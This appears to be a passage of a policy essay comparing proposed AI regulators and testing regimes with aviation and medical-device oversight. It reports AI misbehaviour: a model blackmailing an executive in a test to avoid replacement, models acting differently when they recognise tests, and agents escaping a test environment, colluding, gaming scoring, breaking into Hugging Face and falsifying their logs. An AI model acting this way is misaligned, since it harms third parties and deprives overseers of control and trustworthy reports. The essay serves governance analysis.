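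Amodei used to argue only for disclosure laws. He thought a stricter law, written before anyone knew what form the risks would take, might create pointless paperwork and miss the worst dangers. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for a stricter law, based mainly on the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's models.

An agency could apply the same rules to every developer. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause partly because its rivals would have carried on, and a refusal that applied to all of them would remove that excuse. An agency also loses no customers when it blocks a model's release, and it answers to Congress, which represents at least some of the people who bear the risk without using the product.

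An AI agency modeled on the FAA would still rely on developers' own staff, because the FAA delegates most of its checking to manufacturers, and the 737 MAX showed how badly delegation can fail. The agency would be short of specialists from the start. It would also have to work much faster than the FAA, which says that certifying a new type of aircraft can take five to nine years, while AI developers release new models every few months.

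Officials could misuse the power to block a release, for example to punish a company that had criticised the president. Amodei would limit the power to the four risks and wants protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. In aviation, manufacturers are protected because the FAA publishes its requirements in advance and they can challenge a refusal in court.

### An industry-funded body with government above it

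A month later, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, by Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind and was running it at the time, proposed a standards body similar to FINRA. The body's board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. The body would call a model "frontier" if it scored above a threshold on a set of benchmarks, whatever country it came from, and would leave weaker models alone.

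At first, developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories to test for dangerous abilities and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to bypass its safeguards. Once the tests proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before release in the United States. Hassabis would also let the body coordinate a slowdown among developers if the situation became serious enough.

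This plan addresses funding and speed, which an ordinary agency would struggle with. Industry money could pay salaries high enough to attract people who would otherwise work for a developer, and could buy the computing power for large tests. The body could also replace its tests every quarter, whereas an ISO committee might need three years to write one standard. It would eventually build its own secret tests, so that developers could not train their models to pass them.

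The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), however, oversees FINRA. It must approve most of FINRA's rules, and brokers can appeal to it against FINRA's penalties. Nearly every American broker that deals with the public has to belong to FINRA, so a broker that is expelled generally loses its business. Hassabis's plan includes federal oversight, but the body he proposes would probably need a law from Congress before it could keep a model off the market.

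In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy worry about industry funding. They compare it with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers paid the agencies that rated their bonds. They would not let AI companies fund the work of defining "safe" and "tested". Developers could pay for shared testing equipment instead, and institutions with a record of serving the public would run the evaluations. The three, two of whom are former government AI officials, also warn that a body with early access to every frontier model would be among the world's most valuable targets for spies, a problem FINRA has never had.

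The FDA's review of medical devices suggests that the conflict of interest created by industry funding can be managed. Manufacturers' fees pay for a large part of these reviews, but Congress authorises the fees, and a manufacturer cannot choose its reviewer or take its application to a cheaper one. Credit-rating agencies lacked this protection because a bond seller who disliked one agency could hire another. For AI testing, who pays therefore matters less than whether the payer can choose the tester or stop paying.

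### A standards authority without government

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted a body with federal oversight. The White House drafted an order to create one, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, according to 李's article on a Chinese financial news site, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved.

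On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead alone with the group and hoped to launch it by early 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays the report without independent confirmation and gives the group's tentative name as the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The companies had apparently not launched it by early December.

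The authority would support outside testing before release, set a format for reporting incidents, spell out what the companies' earlier safety promises require, and accredit auditors. The companies have not announced any enforcement powers for it. 李 reports that the working group had not settled membership or whether the authority should run tests itself. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, already does some of this, but several members of the group doubted that it had the resources to keep up.

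This plan is attractive because it needs nobody's permission. Congress may take years to pass a law, and an agency created in 2028 could start with a pool of accredited auditors and a tested incident form. The aviation standards body RTCA is a better precedent for this than FINRA. Like the Standards Authority, RTCA has no legal power, but the FAA accepts its standards, and a regulator could later choose which of the Standards Authority's methods to accept.

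But RTCA's committees let outsiders attend their main meetings, while three competitors are designing this authority. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, The Straits Times reports. The accusation has some legal basis, because rivals that privately agree to delay their products risk breaking competition law even if their motive is safety. No agency like the SEC would supervise them. The authority also could do little about a member that failed a test and resigned.

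### Private testers with a government licence

Amodei's essay allows for private organisations to do the testing, with the government authorising and inspecting them. Supporters call this a regulatory market. The government might require that jailbreaks succeed less than 1% of the time, license several firms to check this, and let each firm develop its own methods. A developer would need a certificate from one of these firms.

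Competing firms could produce better tests than a single agency would, and they could review several models at once. The government would need fewer specialists because it would check a handful of testers instead of every model. Europe already uses notified bodies this way for medical devices. AI testers would face the same pressure to be lenient, since a developer could choose a tester that failed one model in fifty over one that failed one in five.

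An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published by Esther Duflo and colleagues in 2013, suggests a remedy. Factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. The researchers instead randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and had a second team recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit. Random assignment would be easy to arrange for AI because there are only a few frontier developers. Rechecking would be harder because AI testers have no agreed instrument, whereas a second pollution team can measure smoke from the same chimney with the same instrument.

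### No new gatekeeper

David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, dismisses all of this as "a DMV for AI", after the American state offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, reports his argument that models would wait in line for approval and American companies would fall behind Chinese ones that faced no such rules. Sacks also suspects Anthropic of wanting rules that only it could easily meet, and thinks AI is too powerful for anyone to centralise.

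The queue is a serious objection. Suppose an agency can review two models at a time and each review takes 30 days, so it completes about 24 a year. If 36 models a year need a review, the backlog grows by 12 a year, and after two years a developer has to wait a year. If a higher threshold means that only 15 models a year need a review, a queue forms only when several arrive together. Amodei and Hassabis would both exempt less capable models, which would shorten the queue and answer part of the complaint about small companies.

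In some device trials, a manufacturer can begin testing a risky new device on patients 30 days after the FDA receives its application, unless the FDA objects. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer could release its model if the tester had not objected by a deadline, so a slow tester could not hold up the release. But a tester with too few staff could let a harmful model through without examining it.

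A fixed 30-day review would also limit how much ground the United States could lose to China. Each model would reach customers up to a month later, but these delays would not accumulate, because the developer could train the next model while it waited. An open-ended review would be a much bigger handicap. Kahn adds that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content.

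The objection about centralisation is harder to answer. A single gatekeeper's mistake affects the whole country, whereas competing developers may make different mistakes. But only a few developers build frontier models, and they too impose their mistakes on people who have no say in them. The case for leaving releases to developers is weakest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. No agency can take a model back once people have copies, so only a check before release can work.

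### What the law allows at present

Federal policy depends on developers' consent. President Trump's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs the National Security Agency to decide which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers can then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval. However, the administration restricted access to two companies' models that same month, so developers cannot rely on the order's text alone.

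The order covers only cyber capabilities. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), CAISI also tests models for biological and chemical risks before release, under voluntary agreements with the major developers.

Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed the White House accord of 29 September, which is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers: the company controls and monitors its models, an internal team checks that the controls work, an external auditor checks them again, and an independent board committee receives the reports. The accord doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method.

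On 3 December officials met the six companies and set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for monitoring models |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for their controls, and aim to hold the board committee's first compliance review |

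Some states have passed binding laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, but it does not require outside testing or let the state block a release. Illinois passed an audit law, SB 315, in 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Amodei lists all three among the transparency measures Anthropic supported.

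The European Union has the strongest written powers. The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through appointed experts, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California.

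A developer still does not need the Commission's permission before it releases a model in Europe. The Commission's power is more like an airworthiness directive than a type certificate. Intervening after release works for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, because the developer can switch it off.

### What an auditor needs

Whoever checks a model first needs access to it and its records, as well as independence from the developer, the skill to judge the evidence, and a standard to judge it against. An auditor with access to only the public version of the ransomware developer's model could try some new jailbreaks, but would need the test records to interpret its 10,000 refusals. Testing a version without safeguards would show how much harm a successful jailbreak could do.

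According to Nguyen and colleagues, developers now grant such access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. An auditor who writes a harsh report may not be invited back. Nguyen and colleagues propose multi-year agreements that tie access to funding, so that a developer could not quietly withdraw either. The agreements would also cover models that a company uses internally but has not released. Access is better protected in aviation, where Boeing risks not getting its certificate if it refuses to show the FAA a test result.

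Testers who are both competent and independent are hard to find, because most people who can test a frontier model work for a developer or might want to. An auditor who hopes to get a job at the company being audited has a reason to be lenient. Nguyen and colleagues want to make evaluation a profession of its own through stable careers, scholarships and conflict-of-interest rules. That would take years, so early auditors will probably have to borrow specialists from industry and disclose that they have done so.

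The standard is the least developed of the four. Under the accord, each company sets its own minimum internal standards and is due to hire its auditor a month before they have to be in place. The auditor could find that a company had broken its own rules, but not that the rules were too weak. Nguyen and colleagues recommend certifying a developer's processes and continuous monitoring instead of one model's score on one day. This is sensible while the tests are so uncertain, though a process certificate cannot show that a particular model is safe.

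### Reporting and investigating AI incidents

No review before release will catch everything, so regulators also need to hear about failures. The main reporting rules have different deadlines.

| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
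| EU code of practice, for developers that signed | The European Commission's AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

The definitions of an incident differ as well. California's definition covers some cases of a model deceiving its developer, but otherwise mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophic event. An agent that breaks out of a test environment and does no damage might not qualify. Aviation learns a great deal from near misses, which pilots report to NASA in confidence. AI developers' staff have no equivalent, although SB 53 protects employees who warn the authorities about catastrophic risks. The Standards Authority could usefully start by creating a common form for reporting near misses, provided that it sent the reports to someone other than the companies' competitors.

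To investigate a reported incident, an AI version of the NTSB would need a legal right to the records. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, outside researchers published their own account, but no law entitled them to the records. Developers would also need to keep the exact version of the model and its logs after an incident, much as airliners have to carry flight recorders. Otherwise a developer could retrain the model the next day, and investigators would have to test a different one.

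Such an investigator should be separate from the body that approved the model, as the NTSB is from the FAA. Creating an investigator requires less agreement than creating a gatekeeper, because an investigator doesn't delay releases or have to decide how much risk is acceptable. Opponents of a DMV for AI could therefore consistently support an investigator.

### An ICAO for AI

A national regulator cannot inspect a developer in another country. Aviation handles this through ICAO, which sets minimum standards for its 193 member countries and audits their regulators. ICAO has no power to ground an airliner, so it relies on its members to act on what it finds. In May 2021 the FAA decided that Mexico's aviation authority did not meet ICAO standards, and Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States until September 2023.

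In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international AI organisation that would work in a similar way. It would certify countries whose oversight of AI met its standards. Members would not import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, or sell those countries the specialised chips needed to build AI.

ICAO's system works because an airliner has to land, and a country can refuse to let it. A model can cross a border over the internet, and an open-weight model can spread when people copy its files. Chips are easier to control because few countries can make the most advanced ones. But a ban on chips would be a trade weapon as well as a safety measure, so China would have reason to distrust an organisation that could recommend one. Without China and the United States, the organisation would cover few frontier developers.

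Governments have so far agreed on less than this. Stan reports that 21 countries and the EU called on 22 September for international oversight of frontier AI. According to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), Britain wants to use its G20 presidency to build a regulatory coalition of willing countries, and its prime minister planned to present the idea in Florida in December. Executives from several leading developers attended the launch of AI principles at Buckingham Palace on 4 December, but those principles are not meant to shape regulation.

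A coalition could start with something smaller than ICAO. The FAA and EASA accept much of each other's certification work, so manufacturers don't have to repeat it for each regulator. Countries with capable AI testers could similarly agree to share results while keeping the right to do their own reviews. After the 737 MAX crashes, EASA did its own review before letting the aircraft fly in Europe again.

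## Where advanced AI does not fit the model

Any public agency or licensed company that tests frontier models will need methods that suit them. The methods for testing aircraft and medical devices assume, for example, that the product has a known purpose and behaves in use as it did in the test. At least six such assumptions do not hold for advanced AI. Aviation and device regulators have dealt with a milder version of each problem, and some of their solutions work better for AI than others.

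### No bounded intended use

A device maker estimates risk for a stated use and a list of foreseeable misuses, but a general-purpose model has no such defined set of uses. Ziosi and colleagues add that the model's abilities depend on how people word their requests, which tools they connect to it and what other software it works with. Even a complete list of uses would be out of date when a customer connected the model to a new database.

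Device regulators know a version of this problem as off-label use, in which a doctor uses a device for a purpose the regulator has not approved. American doctors may do this because the FDA regulates manufacturers, not medical practice. In the mid-1980s the FDA twice refused to clear a set of bone screws and plates for use in the spine. In 1986 it cleared the parts for use in arm and leg bones, but surgeons put them in spines.

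Off-label use is tolerable mainly because a trained doctor decides whether it suits the patient and is accountable for the result. Some of the original evidence still applies too, since a screw that resists corrosion in a leg will resist it in a spine. A hospital that builds a triage tool on a general-purpose model could fill the doctor's role here by stating the tool's intended use and following ISO 14971. People who use the model directly have no such professional to judge whether it suits their purpose and be accountable for the result.

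For direct use, a developer could limit the actions a model can take instead of what people ask of it. An airliner's flight manual sets a maximum speed whatever the purpose of the trip. Similarly, a model might be allowed to read a customer's files but not delete them, or to run programs but not connect to the internet. Such limits reduce the harm a model can do through its actions, but they don't stop it from giving dangerous advice.

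### Behaviour that changes during a test

An actuator moves the same way on a test bench as it does in an aircraft, but a language model may pick up signs that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, and respond differently.

Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were tests. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for the human comparison group. The researchers asked the question directly, so the result shows how well a model can recognize a test when prompted, not how often it considers the question unprompted.

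In June 2025, Anthropic's researchers measured whether Claude Opus 4 behaved differently when it concluded that it was being tested. They gave it control of email at an invented company, where it could read that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair, and told it to consider whether the situation was real. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test.

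Suppose another model behaves like this, blackmailing in 6.5% of the cases it recognises as tests and 55.1% of the rest, and it recognises 80% of tests. Testers would measure a blackmail rate of about 16% (0.8 × 6.5% + 0.2 × 55.1%), while the rate in real use could be 55%. More tests would make the 16% estimate more precise but no closer to 55%. The rates come from one artificial scenario and a 2025 model, and a model's stated conclusion about whether it is being tested may not be what drives its behaviour. But the example shows how a large, careful test programme could still underestimate the risk.

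An AI model may behave well only when it recognizes that it is being tested. The closest equivalent in medical devices is a manufacturer that behaves well only when it expects an auditor, as Poly Implant Prothèse did before the EU required unannounced visits. AI testers can similarly disguise tests as ordinary work, or study records of real use. But an unannounced auditor sees the real factory, while a disguised test only imitates real use, and more capable models will probably be better at spotting flaws in the imitation.

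In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers track how often models recognise tests and stop further work if the rate reaches a set level, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI also proposed hiding a model's written reasoning from the automated graders used in training, so that the model does not learn to disguise its intentions. These measures help only as long as models keep writing down the reasoning that matters, so disguised testing is a partial answer that could become less effective.

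### People who intend harm

An airliner's safety analysis assumes that parts fail by chance and that the pilots want to land safely. But a criminal who wants help with ransomware looks for a request that gets past an AI model's safeguards, and in jailbreak tests some requests got past even GPT-6 Astra's.

Both industries have cybersecurity rules. EASA has required manufacturers of large aircraft to protect their systems against deliberate electronic interference since 2021. The FAA long handled this through special conditions for individual designs, and in 2024 it proposed a general rule. Since 2023, makers of internet-connected medical devices have had to give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing security flaws after sale. Engineers working under these rules look for ways into the system, judge how difficult each would be to use, and add protection where the consequences would be severe.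 This method does not require a probability of attack per hour, and AI developers can use it too.

But these rules mainly protect a product from outsiders, while the person misusing an AI model is often a customer, and the victim is someone else. Aviation had a similar problem in March 2015, when a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. The captain was kept out by a reinforced door, which airlines had fitted after the attacks of September 2001 to stop hijackers. Airlines protect against dangerous pilots mainly by controlling who becomes one, through licences, medical examinations and background checks.

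A developer cannot vet everyone who uses a chatbot, but it can vet the smaller number who want its most dangerous abilities, as OpenAI did for Astra's advanced cyber tools. This could prevent much of the worst misuse of a model that runs on the developer's own computers, but not of an open-weight model.

### Many copies of one model

Aircraft designers add a second channel because it is unlikely to fail at the same time as the first. An AI developer may run thousands of copies of a model with identical weights, so an input that misleads one copy will probably mislead the others. Using a second copy to check the first therefore risks the same kind of common-cause failure as running identical software in both channels of an aircraft system.

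In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working separately in a test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined 533 agents that were active on a shared message board during the attack. More than 90% quickly joined in. This figure does not cleanly measure how alike the copies were, because the agents read one another's messages and recruited one another. They also came from more than one model, and some refused to take part.

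Some airliners use flight-control computers with different hardware and software to reduce the risk that they all fail in the same way. A developer can similarly use a different kind of system to monitor its model. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its current monitors, which read agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made that estimate after studying the incident and improving its monitoring, so the monitors might do worse against an unfamiliar problem.

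When every aircraft of one type shares a fault, a regulator can ground them all. A developer can shut down a model that runs on its own computers even faster, if its customers can manage without it. Separate monitors and a quick shutdown therefore address much of the objection. But nobody can yet measure how independent a monitor is from the model it checks, especially if both were trained on similar data.

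### Frequent change after approval

Regulators approve a particular design and expect it to stay the same until the manufacturer asks to change it. AI developers replace their models every few months, and a model's behaviour can change even when its weights do not. OpenAI found that adding ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software could reduce agents' tendency to compromise computer systems more than a hundredfold in one of its hacking tests. A regulator that assessed only the weights could therefore misjudge this tendency by a factor of 100.

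An aircraft owner who wants to make a major change to an approved design may need a supplemental type certificate, which covers the change and its effect on the rest of the aircraft. The FDA's predetermined change control plans let a device maker agree on some changes with the agency in advance. An AI regulator could combine these approaches by approving a model together with its instructions, tools and safeguards, and agreeing beforehand which tests to repeat if any of them is modified. Developers can automate many of the tests, so repeating them would be cheaper than retesting an aircraft.

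The approach works best for updates. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes complex new behaviour emerging with each new level of capability, which tests chosen for the old model may miss. A much more capable model should therefore need a new application, as a medical device does for a new intended use.

### Harm too large to learn from

Aviation's deadliest accident, a collision between two airliners on a Tenerife runway in 1977, killed 583 people. Investigators had wreckage and recordings to study, and airlines had time to act on the findings by changing how crews communicate. A pandemic that someone started with the help of AI could kill millions before anyone worked out what went wrong.

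Touzet and colleagues describe AI risk data as sparse and heavy-tailed, meaning a few very large events can account for most of the harm.

Aviation already collects reports of near misses, which can give some warning of such events. If an AI catastrophe requires three safeguards to fail, and each fails independently in one attempt in 100, all three would fail in one attempt in a million. Exactly two would fail about 300 times as often (3 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.99, or roughly 1 in 3,400), so investigators could study hundreds of near misses for each expected catastrophe. But if one cause can disable all three safeguards together, the first serious event might be the catastrophe itself. Near-miss reports are still worth collecting, but they answer the objection only for catastrophes that near misses precede.

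### The Hugging Face incident

The July incident was arguably such a warning, and the main model involved was for internal research only. OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws, so that it could decide which safeguards they needed. It ran the tests without many of the safeguards on its public products.

OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. Many had tasks that may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and most of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. The agents found ways to communicate and to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face and obtained some private data and passwords. Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged messages and about 700 that took part in the attack.

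The two reports differ somewhat on the agents' motive. OpenAI attributes the attack largely to agents looking for answers, while Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, so that their cheating would look legitimate. According to OpenAI, none of this improved the agents' scores, because they had misunderstood the scoring system.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. In late May, one team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, but the leaders who handled it did not know how significant the messages were. OpenAI fixed the faults it knew about and resumed testing. It discovered what had happened after a security alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face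 publicly disclosed the break-in.

Three outside investigators spent a total of only six days at OpenAI, which did not pay them but could remove non-public information from their report. They state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They did not check OpenAI's own report. Unlike an aircraft with a flight recorder, an AI agent may also falsify the records of its own work. The investigators found that at least a fifth of the agents they studied were interested in altering these records, and that about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsified parts.

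A review before release would not have covered this model, because OpenAI did not intend to release it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company assesses severe risks under Californian and European law, covered released models but only some of the risks from internal ones. Requiring more tests before release could make such incidents more likely, because the testing itself was dangerous.

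### Regulating the test itself

In aviation and medicine, testing an unapproved product requires separate permission. To fly a prototype, a manufacturer needs an experimental airworthiness certificate. The manufacturer tells the FAA the purpose of the flights, and the FAA sets limits on them. Test flights must stay over open water or thinly populated land with little air traffic, and the aircraft may not carry paying passengers.

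An investigational device exemption lets a manufacturer try an unapproved device on patients. If the device poses a significant risk, the FDA and an ethics committee must both approve the trial, and patients generally have to give informed consent. The manufacturer must report serious, unexpected harm linked to the device within ten working days. If it decides this harm makes the trial unreasonably risky, it must stop within five working days, and it cannot resume a high-risk trial without approval from the FDA and the committee.

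Under a similar rule, OpenAI would have had until about mid-June, roughly four weeks before the break-in, to report what its staff saw in late May. But the device rule applies to harm, and the agents had not yet harmed anyone. An AI rule would need to cover any escape from a test environment.

A permit for every test would be unworkable, because OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents in this one set of experiments. The FAA can issue one certificate for a programme of test flights within agreed limits, so it does not approve each flight separately. An AI permit could cover a testing facility, including how its computers are isolated, who monitors them and who can stop a run.

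The comparison is weak on containment. A prototype aircraft tested over the desert endangers few people because it is far from them, and it does not try to leave the test area. A model's test environment is software that the model may be able to defeat, so an inspector would have to keep testing the environment as models improve. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a version of this, in which teams of the company's strongest models repeatedly try to escape. OpenAI also now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access.

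### Safety cases for training

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers explain why a system is safe enough to develop, which includes training it, and to deploy. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI supported part of this idea, writing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally this would be a full safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star" because it is difficult to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

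*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜) gives the details. The documentation would cover how training discourages unwanted behaviour and how the company contains and monitors the model. Another member of staff would look for flaws and write a dissent report, and the training team would have to respond. A research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist could each veto the run. Training would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time.

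The proposal addresses part of the complaint by Feakins and colleagues that AI safety cases start too late, and the dissent report is close to Leveson's advice to try to prove a system unsafe. The proposal could also have helped in July. OpenAI later found that unauthorised communication between agents had increased during a training run that contributed to the main model, and a team that had to justify continuing that run would have had a reason to look for such changes. The break-in happened during an evaluation, so a safety case for training alone would not have been enough. OpenAI has since extended its safety reviews to each stage from research to public release.

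OpenAI itself writes the case, criticises it and decides whether to accept it. In November it signed agreements with four outside organisations to assess models during training and internal use. One of them, Apollo Research, will publish two reports and can explain how any deletions affect its conclusions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Such assessors could do much of an inspector's work. But the vetoes OpenAI has described belong to its own executives, whereas the FAA and the FDA are outside regulators that can refuse permission.

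Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have also proposed that all companies prove their safeguards are adequate before their models pass a capability limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the proposal leaves enforcement undecided. The proposal would base the limit partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A regulator would need a better measure before it could apply the same limit to every company.

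### Which problems have answers

Frequent change is the easiest of these problems to solve, because regulators already approve changes in advance and AI developers can automate much of the retesting. Unbounded use and identical copies are harder, but they also mainly need new methods. Developers would have to describe a model by what it can access and do instead of by its purpose, and build monitors that do not share its weaknesses. None of this requires a new authority, although the results will be less certain than for an aircraft part.

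Preventing harm before an AI model is released requires a new institution. The engineering methods exist in outline, and OpenAI has adopted several of them, but no outside body has the routine power to set conditions for a test or refuse to let a halted test restart. Preventing deliberate misuse also requires institutions, because a developer that vets its users cannot tell whether a criminal it turned away has gone to a competitor. Even these institutions would not be enough for open-weight models, and OpenAI expects open-source models to soon reach abilities comparable to those of its July agents.

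Evaluation awareness and harm too large to learn from have no known solution. Disguised tests and near-miss reports reduce these problems, but they cannot show that a capable model will behave well in a situation it treats as real, or that a catastrophe will come with a warning. Each problem also makes the other worse, because engineers who distrust a test usually wait for evidence from actual use, which is too dangerous if the first failure could be a catastrophe.
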